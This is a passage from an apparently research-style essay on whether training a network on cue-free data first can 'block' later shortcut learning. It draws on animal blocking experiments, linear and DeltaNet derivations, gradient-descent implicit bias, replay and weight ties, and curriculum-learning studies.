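In their rejoinder, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had found blocking with two sounds. Their own rats also gave little sign of treating the combination as something new. In the five two-sound experiments where they could check, responding dropped from A to the combination in only two, and neither drop was significant. From the effects in similar published studies, they estimated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, which put the chance of all ten missing it below 0.01%.

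That calculation assumes the published effects are accurate. Four of the ten experiments used only eight rats each, so a 70% chance of success would require a very large effect. Maes and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured positive results. If so, the true effects are smaller and ten failures are less surprising. Either way, the older literature probably overstates how reliable blocking is.

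Seraganian sides with Soto and adds some objections about method:

- In the first three experiments one cue was probably much more salient than the other. The suppression ratios to X were about 0.02 in both groups of the first experiment, and 0.50 or above in both groups of the next two, so there was little room for a difference.
- Cues from different senses can still resemble each other. Dogs that had learned to respond to a pulsing tone but not a steady one responded at once to a pulsing light, and several of the fifteen experiments paired flashing lights with pulsing tones.
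- Maes and colleagues averaged over several tests of X, up to ten in some experiments, while Kamin used one. Repeated tests without the shock or food weaken the response in both groups and could hide a difference between them.
- They relied on one kind of control group, although other kinds were available and some of what animals learn about B may spread to X.

Seraganian also cites a pigeon experiment in which blocking occurred whether or not the two cues came from the same sense. Similarity between the cues could therefore plausibly explain some of the failures, but this has not been established.

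Results in people are also mixed. In *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, Deery and Commins (2025) had 60 people search for a hidden target in a virtual pool. One group learned to use one landmark before a second was added. When only the second landmark remained, this group spent 54% of its time in the correct quarter of the pool, compared with 59% and 46% for the two control groups, and the differences were not significant. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, a task in which about 200 people predicted allergies did produce blocking, but the effect was small (0.15 standard deviations).

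Maes and colleagues do not dispute that blocking exists. Their failures to find it are a weaker objection to premise 2 than they may seem, because a linear model trained on squared error follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule by construction, while it is an open question whether animals do. But the suggested reasons for the failures, such as salience and similarity, have counterparts in networks, so blocking could fail there too.

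### When to expect blocking

The first solution has to be fully learned, and good performance does not always show that it is. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, trained mice to expect sugar after a light, then added a noise. Mice with 200 trials of the light alone later responded less to the noise than a control group did. Mice with 80 trials did not differ significantly from the control group, although their response to the light had already levelled off before the noise was added. When the noise came first and the light was added, 80 trials were enough to reduce the response to the added cue. Similarly, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy while its loss is still well above zero, so it might be better to continue the cue-free stage until the loss levels off too.

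The difference between the two directions matters because shortcuts usually involve the more salient feature. A trainer who teaches shape before texture may be relying on a weak cue to block a strong one. Soto cites earlier studies in which blocking was harder when the added cue was more salient, including one in which lights did not easily block tones as signals of shock. In the worked example, salience makes no difference if the first stage is complete, but otherwise the added cue takes nine-tenths of the residual. The cricket result is more encouraging, since four trials with a pattern were enough to block an odour, even though crickets learn odours more easily than patterns.

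Even after a complete first stage, blocking only delays the shortcut if the cue adds information. Suppose the targets in the two-feature example are now +1 or −1, and the intended feature has the wrong sign on 10% of the training examples, perhaps because of labelling errors. The best weight the first stage can learn for that feature is 0.8, which leaves some error on every example. If the cue is always right, long enough training in the cue stage moves all the weight to it, and the conflict score falls to −1.

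The cue can also gain weight if it brings a larger reward. If the target rises from 1 to 2 when the cue appears, the residual is 1, the cue takes 0.9 of it, and the conflict score drops from 1 to 0.2. The loophole in Deng and colleagues' programming tasks creates this problem only on tasks that the model cannot yet solve.

The cue and the intended feature also have to be distinct to the learner, and they may not be even if a person can easily tell them apart. Suppose a linear model represents noise and light as two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. After learning that the noise predicts the shock, the model responds to the light with strength *ρ* before any trial with the light. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, long training on the noise and light together halves this response to *ρ*/2. A model trained only on the two together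 ends with a response of ½. Earlier training on the noise therefore reduces the response to the light by a fraction 1 − *ρ*, so blocking is complete for unrelated cues but the reduction is only half at a similarity of 0.5.

### Blocking in linear transformers

Qiao tested these ideas in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers let it use earlier parts of its input. In *linear attention*, a layer does this by keeping a fixed-size memory that it updates as each new item arrives. Every item has a key, which is its address in the memory, and a value, which is the content to store. The simplest version adds each new value to the memory. In a variant called DeltaNet, the layer first looks up what the memory already returns for that key, then adds only a fraction of the difference between the new value and the stored one.

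Qiao shows that the DeltaNet update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the key as the cue and the value as the outcome. Suppose each update corrects a fraction *α* of the error, and the first cue appears *p* times with the outcome before the second cue joins it. If the cues are unrelated, blocking reduces the response to the second cue by exactly 1 − (1 − *α*)ᵖ. With *α* = 0.3, one earlier pairing reduces the response by 30% and eight reduce it by 94%, however many combined pairings follow. The simplest version of linear attention has no error term, so the reduction is zero.

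These results describe the update rule, and a trained network might behave differently. Qiao therefore trained small transformers to remember arbitrary pairings, then tested them on blocking sequences, which they had not seen in training. On an index where zero means no blocking, one-layer DeltaNet models scored 0.259 and the simplest linear models scored 0.020. Standard transformers, which use softmax attention and keep every earlier item instead of a compressed memory, scored 0.006. More first-stage pairings led to more blocking in DeltaNet, as the formula predicts.

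The trained DeltaNet models blocked much less than the formula implies, even allowing for the different scales. Qiao traced much of this shortfall to how the networks represented two cues together, which differed from the sum of their separate representations. Making the cues more similar also weakened blocking, from 0.259 to 0.170 at the highest similarity tested. Both results fit the condition that the cues must be distinct to the learner.

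These results concern what a transformer stores from its input while its weights stay fixed. The lack of blocking in standard transformers therefore doesn't mean that training them in stages would fail, since gradient descent does depend on error. Qiao also proved that in a version of DeltaNet whose memory fades a little at each step, blocking weakens as the combined pairings continue. The first association decays, the residual grows back, and the late cue gradually comes to account for it. The same may happen in training, because networks can also forget what they learned earlier.

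## How long the protection lasts in theory

Premise 3 is that the protection lasts as long as the cue stays available. Whether this is true depends on the loss. In the two-feature example, which uses squared error, a complete first stage protects the model indefinitely. With the usual classification losses, the same linear model eventually switches to the cue, though a strong first stage can delay this for a very long time.

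### Squared error and the starting point

Suppose the intended feature has value 1 and weight *w*, the cue has value 3 and weight *v*, and the target is 1. Any weights with *w* + 3*v* = 1 then fit the cue-stage example exactly, so the solutions form a line. Gradient descent moves the weights perpendicular to this line, straight to the solution nearest the starting weights. Larger linear models also end at the nearest solution. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, cite proofs of this for gradient methods on linear least squares.

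If the first stage runs to completion, it ends at *w* = 1 and *v* = 0. That point is already on the line, so the cue stage changes neither value.

Every model in the comparison below trains on the same two examples, to isolate the effect of order. The cue is absent (value 0) in one example and present (value 3) in the other. Each training stage runs until the loss is zero.

| Schedule | Intended weight | Cue weight | Conflict score |
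|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-free stage, then cue stage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both examples mixed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue stage, then cue-free stage | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The mixture scores 1 because only one pair of weights fits both examples. When the cue stage comes first, it leaves the intended weight at 0.1 and the cue weight at 0.3. The cue-free example then raises the intended weight to 1 but cannot change the cue weight, since the cue is absent. The model now outputs 1.9 on ordinary cases and only just gets the conflict case right.

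In this model, cue-first is the order to avoid, and teaching the intended feature first does no better than mixing. Intended-first and mixed training both do much better than training on the cue-stage example alone, which scores −0.8, but that gain comes from having cue-free data at all.

Even the cue-first result weakens with a second pass through both stages, which cuts the cue weight from 0.3 to 0.03 and raises the conflict score to 0.91. The result also depends on the cue being absent in the cue-free stage. In the toy image task, texture is still visible but uninformative. The equivalent here is a cue that is +3 half the time and −3 the other half. Fitting both cases requires a cue weight of zero, so all three schedules then score 1.

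Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks every weight towards zero, removes the protection. The cue-stage example restores only the combination *w* + 3*v*, so the rest of the first solution fades. With a small decay rate *δ*, the conflict score after training time *t* (the step size multiplied by the number of steps) is roughly 1.8 exp(−*δt*) − 0.8, where exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*. The score turns negative at about *t* = 0.81/*δ*, or after 81 units of time for a decay rate of 0.01.

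### Why a classifier drifts towards the cue

Unlike squared error, classification losses have no target that the model can hit exactly. The simplest to work with is the exponential loss, exp(−*m*), where *m* is the model's output in favour of the correct label. Cross-entropy behaves almost identically once the model is confidently right. On the cue-stage example, *m* is *w* + 3*v*, and the loss keeps falling as *m* grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps increasing both weights, and the gradient on the cue's weight, *v*, is three times as large as the gradient on *w*.

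Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier's weights grow without limit during training, while their direction converges to the *maximum-margin* direction. This direction leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. It is also the direction of the smallest weights for which *m* is at least 1 on every example. The theorem assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. It also assumes plain gradient descent with a small, fixed step size and a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy.

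The starting weights don't affect that final direction. The component along it grows like log *t*, while everything else, including whatever remains from the first stage, grows far more slowly or not at all, so the first stage's relative contribution eventually becomes negligible.

For the cue-stage example alone, the smallest weights with *w* + 3*v* ≥ 1 are *w* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.3. Training with squared error from zero weights gives the same result. A classifier that learned the intended feature first therefore ends up with weights in the same direction as one that never did. It gets the conflict case wrong, so premise 3 is false for this model.

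That conclusion holds only if the cue is right on every training example. A single example in which the cue points the wrong way adds the condition *w* − 3*v* ≥ 1, and the maximum-margin solution becomes *w* = 1, *v* = 0. The frequency of such examples affects how long training takes to approach this direction, but not the direction itself.

The drift is also very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from the final direction shrinks like 1/log *t*, where *t* is training time, while the loss shrinks like 1/*t*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights late in training as growing in norm while slowly rotating towards the maximum-margin direction. A trainer who watches only the training loss could easily miss the rotation. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes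 through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the size of the last layer's weights only doubled. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, so the classifier was still changing after its training loss was close to zero.

The final direction also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately, did not reach the maximum-margin direction in a test by Soudry and colleagues. They also report follow-up work showing that the final direction of a related method, AdaGrad, can depend on the starting point. The times derived below are for plain gradient descent.

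### The time until the conflict answer turns wrong

Suppose the first stage ends with an intended weight of *a* and a cue weight of 0, and training then continues on the cue-stage example alone. With very small steps, *w* grows at the rate exp(−*m*) and *v* at three times that rate. Since *m* = *w* + 3*v*, it grows at the rate 10 exp(−*m*), which gives

exp(*m*) = exp(*a*) + 10*t*.

By the time the intended weight has gained an amount *s*, the cue weight has gained 3*s*. The output on the conflict case, *w* − 3*v*, has fallen to *a* − 8*s*, and *m* has risen by 10*s*. The conflict answer turns wrong when *s* = *a*/8, at which point *m* has risen by 1.25*a*. Substituting this into the equation above gives the protection time:

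*t* = (exp(*a*)/10) × (exp(1.25*a*) − 1).

The protection time is about 8 for *a* = 2 and about 7,700 for *a* = 5. Once *a* is fairly large, each increase of 1 in *a* multiplies the time by about 9.5. The time therefore grows exponentially with the strength of the first solution, but it remains finite.

A large weight takes time to build, though, because the gradient also shrinks during the first stage. On the cue-free example, reaching a weight of *a* takes exp(*a*) − 1 units of time.

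| Length of first stage | Intended weight reached | Time in cue stage before the conflict answer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 21 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 560,000 |

Measured this way, the duration of the protection grows roughly as the 2.25th power of the first stage's length, so doubling the first stage makes the protection last nearly five times as long. Accuracy on the cue-free example is 100% in every row of the table, so it can't be used to predict how long the protection will last.

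A more salient cue takes over sooner. If its value is *c* instead of 3, the same derivation gives

*t* = (exp(*a*)/(1 + *c*²)) × (exp(*a*(*c*² + 1)/(*c*² − 1)) − 1).

For *a* = 2, the protection lasts about 410 units when *c* = 1.5, 8 units when *c* = 3, and half a unit when *c* = 10. If the cue is no more salient than the intended feature (*c* ≤ 1), the model never switches to the wrong answer when the two conflict.

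These figures come from a model with two weights, no noise and one training example per stage, so they won't carry over to a real classifier. The general pattern, that confidence built up early slows later learning of the cue, should carry over better because it follows from the shape of the loss.

### Replay

Replay keeps some cue-free examples in the cue stage. In the two-feature model, this changes the weights that training ends at. They must now satisfy both *w* ≥ 1 and *w* + 3*v* ≥ 1, and the smallest pair that does so is *w* = 1, *v* = 0. A classifier trained this way ends up using the intended feature whatever its initial weights.

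A model trained with replay could still get the conflict case wrong temporarily. If the two examples have equal weight in the loss, the output on the conflict case falls by at most 1.07 and then only rises. The first stage therefore prevents the error if it reaches an intended weight above 1.07, which takes about two units of time. If the replayed example has a tenth of the cue-stage example's weight in the loss, the first stage has to reach an intended weight of about 3.0, and at a hundredth it has to reach about 5.1. With an intended weight of 5, the protection ends after 7,700 units of time without replay, but never ends with one cue-free example for every ten others.

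Mixing the two examples from the beginning leads to the same final direction, but the model gets the conflict case wrong at first and corrects it only after about 25 units of time. Here the intended-first order has a temporary advantage over mixing, which matters mainly if training is short or if a model that behaves badly early on can do damage.

Replay can mean returning to earlier tasks in turn, rather than mixing examples within each step. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) studied a linear classifier trained on one task at a time, with a fixed number of gradient steps on each. They proved that if the tasks recur in a cycle or in random order, the classifier converges to the maximum-margin direction for all the tasks combined, whatever its starting weights. This is surprising because training on any one task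 pulls the classifier towards that task's own maximum-margin direction, which can be quite different.

Jung and colleagues' proof assumes that one set of weights can solve all the tasks, that the step size is small, and that every example on the margin has some influence on the solution. The two-feature model violates the last assumption because the cue-stage example lies on the margin but has no influence. Jung and colleagues expect the result to hold without that assumption but did not prove it. When the model trains on both examples simultaneously, Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers such cases, with slightly slower convergence.

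Other recent theory on task order is about forgetting. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) finds benefits in moving between dissimilar tasks and notes that random order is already known to reduce forgetting. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier image classification experiment in which making neighbouring tasks as dissimilar as possible worked better than random order, and better than placing similar tasks together, which the researchers had expected to work best. These results concern how well a model retains several tasks, not which rule it will use when two rules fit the same task. They suggest, though, that a single, clean switch from one kind of data to another is a poor default.

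### Tying the weights to the first solution

A trainer who cannot keep the cue-free examples could instead penalise changes from the model's earlier weights. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) shows why this can be necessary. In the paper's model, a "student" classifier learns to reproduce the labels of a "teacher" that uses only some of the inputs. The irrelevant inputs are zero in the easy examples and random noise in the hard ones, and the curriculum presents the easy examples first.

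When the student saw each example once, the curriculum sped up learning but improved the final accuracy only modestly. When it trained on each set of examples until convergence, the curriculum had no effect. The loss in that case, cross-entropy with weight decay, is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. That point depends only on the final stage's data, so the earlier stages don't affect the result.

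Saglietti and colleagues then added a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the new weights and those from the previous stage. With this penalty, the curriculum clearly beat shuffled training when only a small share of the inputs was relevant. They confirmed the benefit on pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs placed side by side. The label described the left-hand picture, and the right-hand one was a distractor that gained contrast in the later stage. The distractor carried no information about the label, so the experiment shows only that a model can keep ignoring uninformative inputs, which is easier than continuing to ignore a cue that is always right.

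Adding the penalty (*γ*/2) × (squared distance from the first-stage weights) to the exponential loss tests the harder case in the two-feature model. The pull towards the cue weakens as the model becomes more confident, while the penalty's pull towards the first-stage weights grows with distance, so the weights eventually stop moving. They stop on the correct side if *γ* is greater than 8 exp(−2.25*a*)/*a*. This threshold is about 0.04 for *a* = 2 and about 0.00002 for *a* = 5, so even a very weak penalty makes the protection of a strong first solution permanent.

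In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) studied linear classifiers trained to convergence on each task in turn, with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. They proved that, as the penalty's strength approaches zero, each new task moves the weights, apart from an overall scale, to the nearest point where every example of that task has a margin of at least 1. If the weights already satisfy this, they don't move. An intended solution learned completely before the cue stage therefore survives it, as it does with squared error.

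The tie also preserves bad solutions. If the cue stage comes first, the weights move to 0.1 and 0.3, and the cue-free stage then moves them to 1 and 0.3. Both examples now have a margin of at least 1, so further passes change nothing and the conflict score stays at 0.1. Under squared error, a second pass would have raised it to 0.91. More generally, Evron and colleagues report that if repeated regression tasks lead to a joint solution, it is the one nearest the start, whereas repeated classification tasks can settle on a worse one. They also warn that stopping each task early, without a tie, does not give the same solutions.

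### Networks with more than one layer

These results are all for linear models with a single layer of weights. Adding a second layer can make the protection last much longer, because the network learns a cue slowly while the cue's weights are still tiny.

Suppose each of the two weights is the product of two numbers, as in a two-layer network with a separate path for each feature. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the other. Suppose also that the first stage raises the intended weight to 2 while the cue weight stays at its initial value of 0.01 (0.1 times 0.1). In the cue stage, both weights grow by multiplication, and the cue weight's growth factor is the cube of the intended weight's. The cue catches up only when the output on the training example, *m*, reaches about 33. Because the gradient is proportional to exp(−*m*), this takes around a trillion units of time, compared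 with 8 in the single-layer model with the same intended weight.

Premise 3 is still strictly false here, because any positive cue weight eventually takes over, but in practice no training run would last long enough for that to happen. However, how long the protection lasts depends heavily on the cue's initial weight. With 0.1 instead of 0.01, it lasts less than 1,000 units. A pretrained model that already detects the cue would be closer to the 0.1 case. The calculation also gives each feature its own path, whereas features in real networks share weights.

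In this small network, training can approach two kinds of solution, one that uses only the intended feature and one that uses only the cue. The cue-only solution has the larger margin, but if the cue weight is exactly zero, gradient descent never leaves the feature-only solution.

Lyu and Li proved the general version. Their theorem covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. It also assumes a classification loss and a network that has already fitted its training data. From then on, a smoothed measure of the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, never decreases, and the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin. In a linear classifier only the best solution satisfies these conditions, but in a deeper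 network several solutions can. The starting point may therefore decide which one training approaches, so a permanent effect of training order is possible. The theorem does not show whether a network that begins with the intended solution stays near it. Neither does LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for exclusive-or, which starts from small random weights and has the cue present throughout training.

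### Critical learning periods

Experiments suggest that early training can have lasting effects on deep networks. In animals, a *critical period* is an early stage of life when a temporary loss of sensory input does permanent harm. A kitten with one eye covered during this period may never see well with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They blurred the images for the first part of training, then trained the network for another 160 passes through the data with sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. A 40-pass period of blur did the most damage when it began around pass 30, and had little or no effect late in training.

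Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels in the first stage did no lasting harm, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurring did more harm because it teaches the network that fine detail does not exist, while noise teaches it nothing about natural images.

This result shows that the effects of a first training stage can persist through a long second one, even when the second provides everything the network needs. But the lasting effect was damage caused by changing fine visual detail. An early preference for one feature over another, learned in a cue-free stage, might not last as well, and later training on the same photographs can overwrite an early benefit.

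Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to analyse. A deep linear network has several layers but no ReLU or similar step between them, so its output is a linear function of its input. They gave one network two parallel pathways and blocked one from learning for the first 150 passes. The other pathway learned all the features, and the blocked one never caught up because no error remained for it to reduce. The same interruption late in training had almost no effect. The competition was more one-sided in networks with more layers.

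The network computed the same overall function in every case, so this experiment is about where a network stores a solution. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also notes that the effect depends on giving half of the network an artificial defect that the other half compensates for.

A second experiment by Kleinman and colleagues did measure behaviour. The network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 known entries. It trained first on a more complicated table (rank 10, meaning ten independent patterns) and then on a simpler one (rank 5). With two or three layers, a long first stage permanently worsened its guesses for the missing entries. A first table no more complicated than the final one did no harm. With a single layer, the order made no difference only because such a model never updates the missing entries.

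The effect disappeared when the network had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, because the final data then nearly determined the answer. When a texture always matches the label, more data doesn't narrow down the possible solutions in this way, so the starting point can keep affecting the result however large the dataset is.

### Projection in reinforcement learning

The geometry of the squared-error example also appears in a model of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with some agents trained in two stages that had different goals. They described each agent's preferences with ten numbers, using a model partly inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In this model, a training stage moves the numbers to approximately the nearest point at which the current goal has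 a certain fixed value. Blocking occurs here too, because when a feature of the goal is already valuable from the first stage, less of that fixed value remains for a new feature to gain.

The goal's value is finite because the model includes a bonus for keeping the agent's choices somewhat random. Without that bonus, the value would keep growing, as a classifier's weights do. Because the values level off instead, the model implies that the first stage has lasting effects.

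Brown and Young also fitted a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages, and it predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as the full model. They conclude that order has a real effect but explains relatively little of the variation, and that their model may not yet fully capture this effect. They used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained each agent with a single random seed.

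## Curriculum learning: order against content

Researchers have experimented with the order of training data since the early 1990s, usually for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *curriculum learning*, they train a model on easy examples first and harder ones later, hoping it will learn faster or become more accurate. Some researchers have compared this with training on the same examples in shuffled order, and they usually found that the order had very little effect on accuracy. But two models with the same accuracy can rely on different rules, and these experiments did not test for that.

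### Starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences were simple, such as "cats chase dogs", and others were complex, with relative clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. Elman then trained it in five phases, starting with 10,000 simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points each phase until all were complex. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

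Elman got equally good results when he used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory instead. He erased the memory after every three or four words at first, then allowed longer stretches. He thought this worked because early training narrows the range of solutions the network can still reach. Once it can tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, what it learns later builds on those distinctions.

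The same effect can preserve a mistake. Exclusive-or has four input cases, and if the trainer holds back the one in which both inputs are 1, the network learns plain "or", which fits the other three. Elman reports that the network typically can't correct this when the missing case appears. A cue-free stage carries a similar risk, so its examples have to rule out other wrong rules as well as the known shortcut.

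Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit of starting small. They used the same kind of network and six versions of a similar language, most of which added rules about meaning (for example, only dogs could be taken for a walk). For each version, twenty networks trained on 75% complex sentences from the start, and another twenty reached that proportion in stages. Each network made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. Starting small gave worse results overall and was not better in any of the six versions. Rohde and Plaut argue that these networks learn short-range patterns first anyway, so simplifying the input is unnecessary.

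Starting small also gave worse results when Rohde and Plaut used training settings similar to Elman's, with a squared error of 0.107 against 0.088 without it. Both errors are more than twenty times the 0.0042 that networks reached with Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Elman's first network may therefore have failed because of its settings, not because it saw complex sentences too early. Starting small did help in one extreme case, where every sentence in the final corpus was complex and embedded clauses were unrelated to the main clause. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) found that limited memory was also unnecessary, and that it became a hindrance as the language became more like English.

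Neither Elman nor Rohde and Plaut separated the order of the training sentences from their content. According to Rohde and Plaut, Elman's unstaged network trained on 75% complex sentences, whereas the five phases of his staged training averaged 50%. In their own experiment, the staged networks trained on about 46% complex sentences and the unstaged networks on 75%, the same share as in the test. Neither study trained a network on the staged sentences in shuffled order, which would have isolated the effect of order.

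*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the practice and suggested that it could speed up training and, if the loss has several minima, influence which one training reaches. Only the second effect could permanently protect a model from a shortcut, since a model that merely learns faster still ends up with the same rule. In Saglietti and colleagues' theory, a curriculum could even lower final accuracy if the training settings were poorly tuned.

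### Thousands of orderings

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when order helps. They ranked images by how consistently networks classified them correctly when they were left out of the training data. A "pacing function" set how many of the ranked images the network could train on at each point. They tried each of 180 pacing functions with the images ranked easiest first, hardest first, and at random. The random ranking is a control because the training set grows in the same way but difficulty plays no part.

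On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, none of these 540 schedules significantly outperformed ordinary shuffled training over a standard run of 100 passes. The three rankings did about equally well. Many schedules beat the average shuffled run, but a search this large will produce some high scores by luck. If scores vary only by chance, the best of 180 is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. So Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training 540 times and used the best of 180 three-run averages as one of their baselines. They also found no significant benefit on a larger collection of food photographs.

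Networks of similar design tend to learn the same images first. Showing the hardest images first changed the order in which the networks learned them, but not their final accuracy. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the test could not determine whether the networks also learned the same rule.

Easy-first order helped in two situations, one of which was short training runs. On CIFAR-100, it beat shuffling when training lasted the equivalent of one or five passes through the data, but not fifty. At one pass, the random ranking also beat shuffling, so part of the easy-first gain there came from concentrating on fewer images.

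The other case was training with wrong labels. When Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, easy-first order outperformed everything else by a large margin. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise left out the mislabelled images throughout training. This gain came from content rather than order, so deleting those images and shuffling the rest would presumably produce it too.

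### Reasoning models

Order could matter more in reinforcement learning because a model can't learn from problems it never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two small language models, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They sorted problems into four levels, from trivial to hard. The problems included Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange blocks), Countdown (finding a calculation that reaches a target number) and MATH (competition math problems).

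Before training, Qwen solved 16% of the trivial Countdown problems and 0.1% of the hard ones. If all problems at a level are equally difficult, a group of eight rollouts would include at least one correct answer on about 75% of the trivial problems but on fewer than 1% of the hard ones. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce.

Qwen solved no hard Blocksworld problems after training on hard ones alone, but it solved 21.1% or 26.3% of them (the paper gives both figures) after training on a shuffled mixture of all four difficulty levels. This gain came from the content of the training data. To test order, Parashar and colleagues compared the mixture with a strict sequence of levels and with two gradual schedules, called cosine and Gaussian. The table shows the percentage of hard problems solved.

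| Model and task | Untrained | Mixed | Strict sequence | Cosine | Gaussian, best of three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Blocksworld | 0.0 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 0.1 | 18.1 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 17.6 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| Llama, Blocksworld | 1.0 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama, Countdown | 0.0 | 47.9 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| Llama, MATH | 24.1 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 34.3 | 32.3 |

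The Gaussian schedule looks best, but its result depends heavily on the setting. On Countdown, Qwen scored 18.9% and 17.1% with the other two settings, about the same as with mixing. The schedule also changes the proportions of problems at each difficulty level, as well as their order. Its formula implies that the best Countdown setting drew about 4% of its problems from the trivial level, 22% from easy, 43% from medium and 30% from hard, whereas the mixture drew 25% from each. A shuffled run with the same proportions would show how much of the gain came from order, but Parashar and colleagues do not report one.

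The cosine schedule is a better test of order because it has the same overall content as the mixture, averaging 25% from each level over the whole run. It starts with 50% trivial problems and no hard ones, and ends with 50% hard problems and no trivial ones. It did worse than the mixture on Blocksworld and Countdown with both models, and better on MATH.

Parashar and colleagues attribute the cosine schedule's failure on Blocksworld to overfitting on the trivial problems. The failure also depended on the training method. Qwen's accuracy on medium Blocksworld problems under this schedule rose from 15.5% to 96.4% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out problems on which all rollouts fail or all succeed.

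Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from any order. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They compared shuffled data with four ordered schedules, using the same number of gradient updates for each. Two schedules used one difficulty level at a time, starting with the easiest or the hardest, and the other two gradually added levels from either end. The researchers tested the models on new problems, both at the training levels of difficulty and at harder ones.

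In one task, GRPO was used to train the models on problems of up to five reasoning steps. On problems with eleven or more steps, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters improved from 44% to 87% with either shuffled or easy-first training. The 1-billion version improved from 3% to 27% with shuffled training and to 28% with easy-first training. Order also made no consistent difference when models learned from worked solutions. The ordered and shuffled runs did not have exactly the same content, because each ordered run repeated its final phase. In the five-step task, the easy-first run that trained on one level at a time spent a third of its training on the hardest level, compared with a fifth for shuffled training. The extra training on that level should have helped it on harder test problems, but it did almost no better than shuffled training.

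The two studies may disagree because their models started from different levels of ability. Even the 1-billion-parameter Llama could solve 39% of the five-step problems before training, so shuffled training could provide successes to learn from at every level. Qwen had almost no successes on the harder Blocksworld and Countdown problems. Its results on MATH also fit this explanation, because it could already solve some of the hard problems and the best schedule beat mixing by only 2.4 points. Llama's results on MATH do not fit, because mixed training made it slightly worse while every ordered schedule improved it. Mordig and colleagues also caution that they tested only fixed schedules, and that order might affect learning speed more than final accuracy.

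### Comparing orders fairly

In the toy task, a staged run that trains on 5,000 images at *p* = 0.25 and then 5,000 at *p* = 1 should be compared with a shuffled run on the same images. A third run, with the *p* = 1 images first, would show whether it matters which stage comes first. All three runs should have the same number of steps and be scored on conflict images. A fourth run, on 10,000 images at *p* = 1, would show how much the cue-free images help regardless of order.

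If the cue-free-first run scores highest, early training has a lasting influence (a primacy effect). If the cue-first run scores highest, that would suggest that the most recent data influences the model most. If shuffling scores highest, the trainer should mix the images.

Several details could distort the result:

- Many training recipes reduce the step size over time. The last stage then changes the weights less, which could look like a primacy effect. A repeat with a constant step size would check for this.
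- A trainer who tries ten staged schedules and reports the best should compare it with the best of ten shuffled runs.
- The protection may wear off, so the trainer should repeat the conflict test throughout the cue stage and not only at the end.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, so the runs can share the same problems and number of rollouts but not the same data.

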